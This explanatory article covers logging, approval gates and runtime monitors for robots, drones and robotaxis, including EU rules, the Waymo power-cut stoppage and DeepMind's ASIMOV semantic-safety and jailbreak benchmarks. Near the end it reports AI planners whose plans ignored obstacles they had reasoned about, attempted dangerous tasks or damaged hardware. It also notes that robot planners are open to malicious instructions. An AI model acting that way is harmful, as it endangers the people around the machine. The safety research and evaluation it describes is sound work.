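Until standards written for machines exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the new AI requirements. EN 18229-1 could provide the first detailed logging rules for some robots, if it is ready and harmonised in time. Those rules would help after the collision with the shelf only if the manufacturer treats a wet floor as a change in the surroundings worth recording.

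Road vehicles and drones were already in Section B. When the Commission writes certain new rules for them, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Those requirements include logging under Article 12 but not the retention periods in Articles 19 and 26. The July 2026 Regulation added this instruction to several more articles of the EU's aviation law. According to the Regulation's introduction, the Commission should respect the aviation sector's technical features and existing authorities.

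"Taken into account" is weaker than "reflected", and there is no deadline like the one for machinery. The Commission could consider the logging requirement and decide that existing aviation records are enough. This matters more for drones whose operators mainly keep flight and maintenance records than for driverless cars, because the UN rules already require those cars to have a recorder (the DSSAD).

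### Which duties carry over

The table combines what the law provides with what would be useful on a robot. The last three rows are good practice for software agents, but the AI Act doesn't name them as separate requirements.

| Duty or practice for software agents | Does it carry over? | What changes on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Altered | It measures continuously and has to select what to save |
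| Record events that help identify risks (Article 12) | Altered | It also needs near misses and data on its surroundings |
| Record substantial changes (Article 12) | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Support monitoring by the maker (Article 12) | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Maker keeps logs for six months (Article 19) | Altered | Different data need different periods |
| User keeps logs for six months (Article 26(6)) | Not at all | The new machinery rules don't have to include it |
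| Minimum fields for biometric identification (Article 12) | Not at all | They matter only if the robot identifies people |
| Log the reasoning text | Not at all | Without a language model, it has no such text |
| Log tool calls and permissions | Altered | It logs motion commands and the safety controller's interventions |
| Make tampering detectable | Unchanged | Nothing |

A record of the objects a robot detected and the path it chose can help explain a decision when there is no reasoning text. Some robots now take their plans from language models, so they produce both this record and reasoning text.

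A single retention period for all data would suit some machines but not others. Six months of the pallet robot's scanner data would take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A driverless car that produces 43 terabytes of raw data a day would accumulate nearly 8,000 terabytes in the same time. The Commission could instead require companies to keep records of a few events, such as stops, restarts and collisions, for a long period and detailed sensor data for a shorter one. After an injury, the company should keep both until the investigation and any court case are over, because an injured worker may need more than six months to bring a claim.

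## Can a robot's actions be approved or blocked before they happen?

Even a complete log of the pallet robot's collision would only have explained it afterwards. Companies that run software agents try to prevent mistakes with gates, which are controls applied before an action takes effect. A permission list restricts what an agent may do, such as letting it dispatch robots 1 to 12 but not change their speed limits. Human approval holds an important action until someone has read and approved the request. An isolated test environment lets the agent work on a copy of the database, so engineers can inspect the result before anything real changes.

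A robot's controller can check a permission list in well under a millisecond, so delay isn't a problem. But a list can only allow or forbid a type of action. Driving forward may be safe in an empty aisle and deadly when a worker is kneeling in it, but the list must allow both or forbid both. Test environments carry over from software agents to robots less well than permission lists do, because nobody can make an exact copy of an aisle with detergent on the floor.

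Waiting for human approval is nearly always a problem for a machine that is already moving. The wait is usually harmless for a change to a stock record, but a software agent that blocks cyberattacks may be useless if it has to wait ten minutes.

### How long a machine can wait

A car at 30 mph covers 134 metres while someone takes ten seconds to approve its next manoeuvre. If it stopped to wait for approval, it would be stationary in traffic.

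A drone can hover while it waits for approval, but hovering drains the battery. Suppose a delivery drone arrives over a garden with eight minutes of battery left and needs six to fly home. If it waits more than two minutes for someone to approve the drop, it won't have enough battery to get home.

Each of these machines has a time limit for checks, beyond which it loses a safe option. For a machine that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, the limit is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, divided by the speed.

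| Machine | Speed | Clearance | Braking distance | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet robot, braking gently | 2 m/s | 5 m | 2 m | 1.5 s |
| Car on a wet road | 13.4 m/s | 40 m | 22 m | 1.3 s |
| Drone flying towards a crane | 8 m/s | 10 m | 8 m | 0.25 s |

The machine's own reaction time must fit within the same period. If the car needs half a second to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, 0.8 seconds remain for any further check, which is hardly enough time for a person to read a request.

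An approval can also be out of date when it arrives. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, enough to cross most streets. A junction that was empty when a remote worker checked it may therefore have someone in it when the approval to turn arrives ten seconds later.

The NTSB is investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent helped only after the impact, by calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

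### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Only a program can check a moving machine's actions quickly enough, and it has to run on the machine itself. Such a program is called a runtime monitor. A well-known design for one is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller, a simple backup controller and a rule for switching between them.

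A delivery drone might have a learned planner that finds efficient routes between buildings. Nobody can prove that the planner will never steer towards a wall. A backup controller can only brake, hold its height and hover, so engineers can test it thoroughly and prove some of its properties mathematically. The drone follows the planner's routes unless the planner steers it too close to a wall, in which case the backup takes over.

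The switching rule has to give the backup control while there is still time to stop the drone safely. At every cycle, it checks whether the backup could still stop the drone safely if the planner stayed in control for one more cycle. If not, it switches immediately.

ASTM International's standard practice F3269 applies this idea to aircraft. It describes how to use a function that is too complex to verify by the usual methods, provided that a monitor and a recovery function keep the aircraft within safe limits. Developers can focus on verifying those smaller parts, as the maker of a warehouse robot does with its laser scanner and safety controller.

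The monitor needs its own reliable information. Amazon's drones cut their motors in 2024 because of faulty lidar readings, and a monitor relying on the same lidar would not have stopped them. The backup also has to be safe from any position in which it might take over, which is easy for a wheeled robot that brakes but hard for a humanoid in mid-stride.

Designers must also decide when the complex controller may take over again. If the drone switches back as soon as it is barely safe, the planner may steer towards the same wall, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. A common remedy is to require a larger safety margin for switching back than for switching away.

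### Keeping the safety margin above zero

Simplex replaces one controller with another. A control barrier works more gradually, by changing an unsafe command only as much as necessary. It starts with a safety margin, usually written h. For a machine approaching a stationary obstacle, the margin is the clearance minus the distance it needs to brake:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the clearance, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. The drone in the table is flying at 8 metres a second towards a crane 10 metres away and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 8 metres to stop, so its margin is 2 metres.

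Suppose the drone sends its next command to a remote server for a safety check that takes 0.3 seconds. It travels 2.4 metres while it waits, and the margin falls to −0.4 metres. Even if the server returns a brake command and the drone brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the crane at about 1.8 metres a second, because the command arrives 0.05 seconds too late. During a 5-millisecond check on board, the drone would travel only 4 centimetres.

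The control barrier has two conditions. The margin must stay at or above zero, and it may shrink no faster than a set rate, which falls as the margin gets smaller:

h ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number the engineers choose. If α is 2 per second, a margin of 6 metres may shrink at up to 12 metres a second, but a margin of 2 metres may shrink at only 4 metres a second. Since the permitted rate falls to zero along with the margin, a drone that obeys the rule can approach the limit without crossing it.

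The monitor then calculates which commands satisfy the rule. If the drone holds its speed at 8 metres a second, its braking distance stays the same, so the margin shrinks at 8 metres a second. If it brakes at full strength, its braking distance shrinks as fast as the clearance, so the margin stays constant. If it brakes at half strength, the margin shrinks at 4 metres a second. The table shows what the monitor allows at this speed when α is 2.

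| Clearance | Margin | Fastest permitted loss of margin | Command allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 6 m | 12 m/s | Accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 12 m | 4 m | 8 m/s | Hold speed |
| 10 m | 2 m | 4 m/s | Brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 8 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Brake at the full 4 m/s² |

A smaller α makes the drone slow down earlier and more gently. With an α of 1, it would have to start slowing 16 metres from the crane, compared with 10 metres with an α of 4.

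The mathematics guarantees safety only if its inputs are right. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10.7 metres to stop and its actual margin is −0.7 metres, but the monitor still calculates a margin of 2 metres. Engineers can use the weakest braking they expect, but the drone will then fly more slowly even on calm days. The formula also assumes the crane stays still. If its boom swings towards the drone at 2 metres per second, the drone needs another 4 metres because it takes two seconds to stop.

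Calculating a margin is also much easier for some dangers than others. A sensor can measure the distance to a crane, but not the chance that a child will run out from behind a parked car. A monitor for that second danger has to rely on a prediction or keep the car slow near parked cars.

### Gates that have time to work

Human approval works well before a machine starts moving, for example when a dispatcher studies a drone's route or a commander sets the limits of an autonomous weapon's attack.

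A mission approval can become outdated, just as Amazon's morning scan in Tolleson became outdated when a building crew raised the crane. Approvals therefore need an expiry time, and the machine still needs a monitor that quickly detects changes before the approval expires.

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a machine must not cross. Engineers or managers can take weeks to draw it, and the machine then checks its position against it many times a second. The check has to leave enough distance for the machine to react and brake. A drone flying towards the boundary at 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, needs 60 metres to stop, so it has to start responding at least that far from the boundary.

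The EU's Machinery Regulation makes some of these limits compulsory. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Autonomous mobile machines must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

A speed limit gives every other check more time. If the pallet robot slows from 2 metres a second to 1, its time budget with 5 metres of clearance rises from 1.5 seconds to 4.5.

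A machine can also be programmed not to start outside its operational design domain. A drone can stay on the ground in strong wind, and a robotaxi can stay parked when a trip would take it into thick fog. This is one of the safest gates because the machine is already in a safe state. It is less useful when conditions change mid-journey, because the machine then has to find somewhere safe to stop.

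Companies and regulators can impose such limits on whole fleets. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

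The DMV has a strong case for keeping Waymo's cars off freeways. Waymo points out that the recent incidents on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo made in response to similar incidents in May. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger to construction workers there without anyone having to judge whether the latest correction works. However, it also stops trips that would have been safe, and it is a very slow way to block unsafe driving, since the cars had been entering construction zones for months.

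### What a remote supervisor may do under EU law

Section 3.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III sets rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines remotely. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to the supervisor and accepts a few orders. These rules will cover robots like our pallet robot, but not road vehicles or aircraft.

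The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and safe state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through something like a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working.

Suppose the pallet robot stops in an aisle because its scanner has detected a strip of plastic. A supervisor who can see the aisle on camera may move the robot to a parking bay, but may not use the supervisory function to raise its speed limit or switch off the scanner. The Regulation also requires the robot's control system to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives the order. If a worker steps in front of the robot while it is driving to the bay, the robot must stop without waiting for the supervisor to notice.

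This arrangement avoids slow human approval because the supervisor doesn't approve each movement. They can intervene when something has gone wrong, and a mistaken order to start should not override the robot's own protection. However, that protection works only for the hazards it covers. It might not have helped the dock coordinator under the forklift's raised forks, unless a supervisor could see that space and had to approve the restart.

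If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate. This seems to mean that the device and its connection must be working, so that alerts can reach a supervisor and orders can reach the machine. It doesn't seem to require someone to watch every robot all the time, because the Regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance".

Losing the connection can then be a problem in itself, because if a warehouse's wifi fails, 200 robots might all have to stop at once, including any in front of a fire exit. The Regulation requires that losing the network not lead to a hazardous situation, but section 3.2.4 doesn't specify how quickly the machine must stop or whether it may move away from the exit first. The maker has to resolve this in the design, for instance by keeping robots' routes away from fire exits or by letting a robot finish a short move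 to a marked bay.

The rule is more explicit for machines that a person drives by remote control, which must stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a specified time. With a half-second limit, a robot travelling at 2 metres a second moves another metre before it begins to brake.

### San Francisco's power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the delays contributed to congestion.

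In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) explains that a car with an unanswered request waits until an agent deals with it. The filing gives this timeline:

- By 12 p.m. some traffic lights were out, but the cars had no notable problems in the first few hours.
- At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own buildings were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer.
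- At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Together, these stops lasted at least 53 hours. Not all of them happened at dark traffic lights, and Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest staff had to retrieve it.

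A small team can answer requests from a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for all its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If 300 cars sent requests at the same moment and each took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait two and a half minutes for an answer, even if all 70 workers were free. A power cut causes this kind of surge because many cars run into the same problem at once.

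It is less clear how much of the delay came from lost connections. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also mentions a network failure. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both could have happened, and bystanders couldn't have told which had stopped a car. The cause affects the remedy, because extra staff can shorten a queue but can't help a car that has no connection.

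### What the stops cost the city

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Stationary Waymo cars also delayed public transport in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes.

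The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that the true number is probably higher, because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also says the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One likely reason is that cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark junctions.

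Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These are sensible changes for power cuts, but they help less in a disaster that leaves the cars unsure about something else, such as an earthquake that might cover the road in rubble but leave the traffic lights working.

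Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup for remote operations. San Francisco has asked for compulsory emergency plans, which companies would test in exercises with the city.

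Waymo told the utilities commission that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address. That is hard to accept when an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's request is reasonable because an exercise could reveal an overloaded hotline before a real emergency. Waymo's cars had also needed confirmation during smaller power cuts, but they had not sent enough requests at once to expose the problem.

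Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human interference would be safer. Whether he is right depends partly on how often a remote worker's answer prevents a mistake. The wait adds little safety if workers almost always confirm what the car was about to do, but if they correct one crossing in a hundred, the 7,000 crossings could have included about 70 mistakes without them. Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't give the correction rate.

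A remote worker's answer can also cause a mistake. In one of the school bus incidents in Austin, a Waymo car stopped and asked remote assistance whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. A better view or clearer instructions would probably have helped the worker more than a faster connection.

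One remedy would be to let remote workers make a car more cautious but never less, so that a wrong "No" could not release it. But a car stopped at a traffic light that has lost power needs a worker's permission to go. As a compromise, the worker could release the car while its software keeps checking for pedestrians, traffic and school bus stop arms, and stops the car again if it detects danger. This resembles the EU's rule for supervised machines. It would still fail if the software couldn't recognise the stop arms, which may be why the car requested help.

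### When stopping causes harm

A software agent usually does nothing if its request for approval goes unanswered. A robot needs a fallback that remains safe if nobody ever answers, and standing still isn't always safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine doesn't need an emergency stop device if one wouldn't reduce the danger.

| Machine | Possible fallback when no answer comes | How it could go wrong |
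|---|---|---|
| Pallet robot | Brake, lower the load and wait | It blocks a fire exit |
| Driverless car | Pull over at the next clear space; stop in the lane only if there is none | Someone is under or beside the car |
| Delivery drone | Hover briefly, fly home, then land at a reserve site | The wind leaves too little battery |

The Cruise accident in San Francisco shows why a single fallback isn't enough. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side-on collision, but it was terrible with a pedestrian under the car. The software has to choose between fallbacks, and it can choose the wrong one if it misclassifies the collision.

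A fallback that suits one car may also fail when hundreds use it together. Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He warns that this may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Waiting also uses energy, and in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

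Needless stops are also dangerous at speed, as the rear-end collisions with Zoox's robotaxis showed, but delaying braking to avoid false alarms, as Uber did, can be dangerous too. A car has to brake on uncertain evidence, and its designers have to decide how strong that evidence must be.

One way to set the threshold is to compare the expected harm of braking with that of not braking. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C the harm of a collision and S the harm of a needless stop. Braking is better when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × S. On a quiet street, hitting a pedestrian might be 1,000 times worse than braking for nothing, so the car should brake if p is above about 0.1%. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a collision might be only 20 times worse than a needless stop, so the threshold rises to about 5%.

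Small risks add up across a fleet. If Waymo's cars braked hard unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles, they would do so about 17,000 times a month. If one in 1,000 of those stops injured someone, about 17 people would be hurt each month. A higher threshold for braking would reduce the number of unnecessary stops, but the cars would then brake too late for some real pedestrians. Better sensors or a lower speed could reduce both kinds of error by giving the car more information, or more time to gather it, before it had to brake.

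## What changes when a general-purpose model plans the robot's actions?

The pallet robot we have described so far receives precise jobs and carries them out with software written for that purpose. Some makers now let a general-purpose AI model, trained on huge amounts of text and images, decide what the robot does. A clerk can tell such a robot to put a pallet "somewhere out of the way", and the model works out the steps. This makes the robot more flexible, but it also allows mistakes that laser scanners can't detect.

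### Two ways to connect a model to a robot

In one design, engineers give a language model a fixed list of skills, such as "drive to", "lift" and "lower", and the model chooses which to use next. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, can work this way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model gets Spot, a four-legged robot, to fetch a snack by calling the robot's navigation and arm functions. The model outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), so other software has to turn its decisions into movement.

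Each call to a skill is a good point at which to log the planned action and block it if necessary. A call such as "Lower pallet 402 beside door C" specifies the action and the place before the forks move. A program can check the call in milliseconds, and a person can check it too if the robot is standing still.

The other design is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists the output of one such model as "Action". A VLA that controls 14 joints 50 times a second produces 42,000 numbers a minute. A recorder can easily store them, since at four bytes each they fill about 10 megabytes an hour, and a runtime monitor can check them for speed or force. But no single number represents the decision to leave the pallet by door C, so a gate has nothing to approve or refuse.

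Many robots combine a model that plans with a model that acts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that ER 2 plans the steps of a task and a vision-language-action (VLA) model carries them out.

| Design | Natural log entry | Natural gate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with fixed skills | Every skill call | Before each skill |
| VLA alone | The instruction, then only images and motor commands | Before the task starts |
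| Language model directing a VLA | Every step it hands to the VLA | Before each step, but not during it |

In the combined design, shorter steps give a gate more chances to stop an unsafe action. If the planner sends the VLA the instruction "clear the aisle", the robot might move ten objects without another check. If the planner must send a separate instruction for each object, a gate can block the one to move the fire extinguisher.

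Some researchers are combining features of the designs. *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026) describes a VLA that can also write out its reasoning and call digital tools. A recorder could save this text, but the tools only clean up poor camera images before the model chooses a movement. A log of those calls would show that the model had sharpened an image, but not what it was about to do.

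Fixed skills also help language models succeed. Anthropic's Claude models completed the full task at most 5.5% of the time when they controlled robot arms at a low level. Newer models did better when they could call on separately trained movement policies. For now, using fixed skills is therefore both easier to check and more practical for a language model, although a VLA trained to move a robot doesn't have the same difficulty with low-level control.

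### When the movement is safe and the act is not

A semantic hazard is a danger that comes from an action's meaning in context, even though the movement itself is safe. Robotics safety research used to concentrate on collisions and other hazards close to the robot, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a 2025 DeepMind paper that introduced a test for semantic hazards.

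Suppose the pallet robot follows the clerk's instruction by leaving the pallet in front of a fire exit. With nobody nearby, it approaches the door at half a metre per second, brakes gently and stops half a metre away. The collision monitor calculates a positive safety margin throughout and allows every command, as its designers intended, but the pallet becomes a danger when someone needs the exit.

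A check on the plan could prevent this. Engineers can write a rule that the robot must never lower a load within two metres of a fire exit, and a program can compare each proposed location with a map of the exits. Rules can also cover the order of events, such as requiring a robot that opens a fire door to close it before starting another job.

Like other runtime monitors, these rules miss dangers nobody anticipated. If builders open a temporary exit and nobody updates the map, the check will still allow a pallet there. It will also allow a pallet that sits three metres from the door but blocks the only route to it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly argues that rule-based monitors can stop an explicitly dangerous action but work less well when the instruction sounds harmless and the danger develops during the task. Blocking an action also leaves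 the job unfinished. A robot that stops beside the exit with the pallet still on its forks may obstruct the door just as badly, so it needs somewhere else to put the pallet.

A plan-level check can also be too strict. A guardrail that refused every task would score perfectly on refusals but be useless. *RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a guardrail written as executable safety rules, therefore measured both how often simulated robots refused dangerous tasks and how often they still completed ordinary ones.

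### What DeepMind tests

DeepMind calls its family of semantic safety tests ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, the most fully documented version. AI models turned US hospital injury reports and a list of physical limits on robots into written scenarios, images and short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The table gives results for leading models as of September 2025.

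| Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Identify the likeliest injury | 92% correct, on average for three top models |
| The same scenarios | Judge how a proposed action affects the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| 287 videos | Find the last moment to prevent the injury, within half a second | 56% correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 images | Point only to objects that a robot can handle within its limits | Violations in 39% to 75% of cases |

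In the image test, the instructions might say that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm, up to 20 kg with both, and nothing heavier. The model then has to point to the objects the robot can lift. If any point lands on a forbidden object, the answer counts as a violation.

These models were better at recognising a danger described in writing than at predicting how an action would affect it, but prediction matters more for a robot. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is a problem because robots often need them to respond in time. All the models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

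The July 2026 release added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the decisions the planner makes while directing other software. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed only once the area was clear.

ER 2 can also identify when an event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, but its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. Our pallet robot, moving at 2 metres per second, covers nearly 2 metres in that time. A scanner that reacts within a tenth of a second is much better suited to emergency stops.

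Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a newer DeepMind model in November. Because robot planners are vulnerable to malicious instructions, DeepMind also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how well a model resists them. Press reports give different results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) gives 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, and 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The improvement over ER 2 is large in both reports. The test has 1,500 prompts according to UA.News, so Argon would have failed on about 8 of them by Infobae's figure and 18 by UA.News'.

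Infobae reports that a method for checking the robot's reasoning as it works raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. If these are relative increases, the 43% rise could be from 60% to 86%, or from 20% to 29%. A warehouse would need to know the actual rate before letting the robot work beside its staff.

### How far a developer's own test can be trusted

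Infobae notes that nobody outside Google has verified the November figures. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing ASIMOV-2.0 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, because other researchers can run them on any model they have access to. But a repeat run would still use DeepMind's questions, and DeepMind's choices affect what a high score means.

Google used its own models to write the scenarios and generate the videos for the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 recognised dangers much less accurately in video than in text, with gaps of 27% and 40%, while the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only modestly. Gemini may have been better at understanding video, or the Google-generated videos may have suited it. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct.

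Jindal and colleagues also dropped scenarios on which the raters disagreed. This makes the scoring fairer but removes borderline cases that cause trouble in practice. For example, five people might well disagree about whether a pallet two metres from a fire exit is dangerous.

After training on 200 extra examples, a model broke the stated limits less often than any major model tested. This is encouraging because it took so little data. However, the examples were produced with the same method as the test, so the model may have learned the style of the test as well as the safety lesson. Trials with real cameras in an untidy warehouse would help show whether it did.

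A benchmark score cannot be converted into a performance level, because the score measures wrong answers per question, while the level is based on dangerous failures per hour. As a rough illustration, suppose a planner faces one real semantic hazard every 100 hours and handles 99.5% of them correctly. It would make a dangerous mistake about once every 20,000 hours, whereas level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

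Google doesn't present its models as a replacement for certified protection. In the model card for ER 2, it tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the models' ability to detect people and stop "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Removing a warehouse's scanners because a model scored well on ASIMOV would go against this advice.

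### What other researchers have found

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews research on AI agents that control machines. In one study, an agent discussed the obstacles around it in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. In another, researchers stopped their tests on real robots after a leading model damaged the hardware while controlling the gripper directly.

The review also covers SafeAgentBench, which gave household robots in a simulator dangerous tasks. The most cautious of nine agents refused only 10% of the detailed ones. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites this as evidence of a "profound deficit" in current models' safety awareness, but the agents ran on GPT-4, which is far behind today's models. The results for one agent, ProgPrompt, still show why tests should separate refusals from failures. It refused 7% of the tasks and completed 51%. In the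 other 42% or so, it apparently tried to do something dangerous and failed. A more capable model with the same refusal rate would have caused more harm.

Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold 27% of the time. One of the dangerous tasks was putting a can of flammable material on a hob, a harmless movement with a dangerous result. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%. This is a second-hand account, and the tests differ from Google's, so the percentages aren't comparable. The effect of blurring still matters because dust on a lens could have a similar effect in a warehouse.

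### Is a verified safety layer enough?

Some engineers would put a verified safety layer beneath the model and accept that the model will make mistakes. Their best argument, the usual one for a runtime monitor, is that engineers can verify a simple program but not a complex model. The monitor also stays the same when a supplier updates the model, and no instruction can stop the monitor from braking.

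The opposing view is that makers have to assure the model itself, because only the model deals with the meaning of an action. The monitor can't detect a blocked fire exit, a can of solvent beside a heater or a heavy box on a weak shelf. Engineers can add a rule for each of these, but a model that accepts any instruction can lead the robot into situations that no rule covers. Because stopping can be dangerous too, the robot needs a planner that can find a safe way to finish.

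The choice depends largely on whether engineers can list the dangers of a place in advance. In a mapped warehouse they mostly can, and they can also mark the exits, weigh each load, and give the robot only the skills its job requires. The safety layer can then enforce most of the important limits, and an error by the model will usually cause a delay rather than an injury. Dangers are much harder to list in a home, where they include medicines, hot drinks, cleaning products and small children, often in new combinations. A home robot still needs a safety layer to limit its speed and force, but that isn't enough. Until there is better evidence about the models, the safest course is to limit what the robot can do, for instance by giving it no skill for handling medicines.

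Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* advises developers to connect the vision-language-action (VLA) model to both a reasoning model for semantic safety and safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

Using one model to check another helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 jobs. If a second model misses one in 20 of these proposals, one job in 20,000 goes wrong. But if both models learned from similar data, the second might miss half of them, so one job in 2,000 goes wrong. Makers who rely on a second model should measure how often it catches the planner's actual errors, because its average benchmark score doesn't measure this.

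### One record for the plan and the motion

After an accident, an investigator needs to connect what the model decided with what the robot did. A software agent's trace covers the decision, and the robot's own log covers the movement. A joined record puts both on one clock. For the pallet at the fire exit, it might look like this:

| Time | Line | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:03.1 | Instruction | Clerk 12: put pallet 402 somewhere out of the way |
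| 14:20:03.2 | Versions | Planner 5.1; movement software 2.3; safety controller 1.8; site map 44 |
| 14:20:05.4 | Plan | Storage lanes are full. There is free floor beside door C. |
| 14:20:05.6 | Skill call | Lower pallet 402 beside door C |
| 14:20:05.7 | Plan check | Allowed: outside all marked zones |
| 14:20:52.3 | Motion | Speed 0 m/s; forks lowered |
| 14:20:52.3 | Scanner | Protective zone clear |
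| 14:20:52.4 | Camera | Image 8841 saved |

The scanner and motion lines in the log rule out a collision or a braking fault. If image 8841 shows an exit sign above door C and site map 44 doesn't include that exit, the investigator knows why the plan check failed. The warehouse can then correct the map and search the record for other pallets near the same door.

The single clock is especially important if the planner runs on a distant computer. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay, according to UA.News. The robot may have moved by the time a decision arrives, so each plan entry should give both the time of the decision and the time of the image it relied on.

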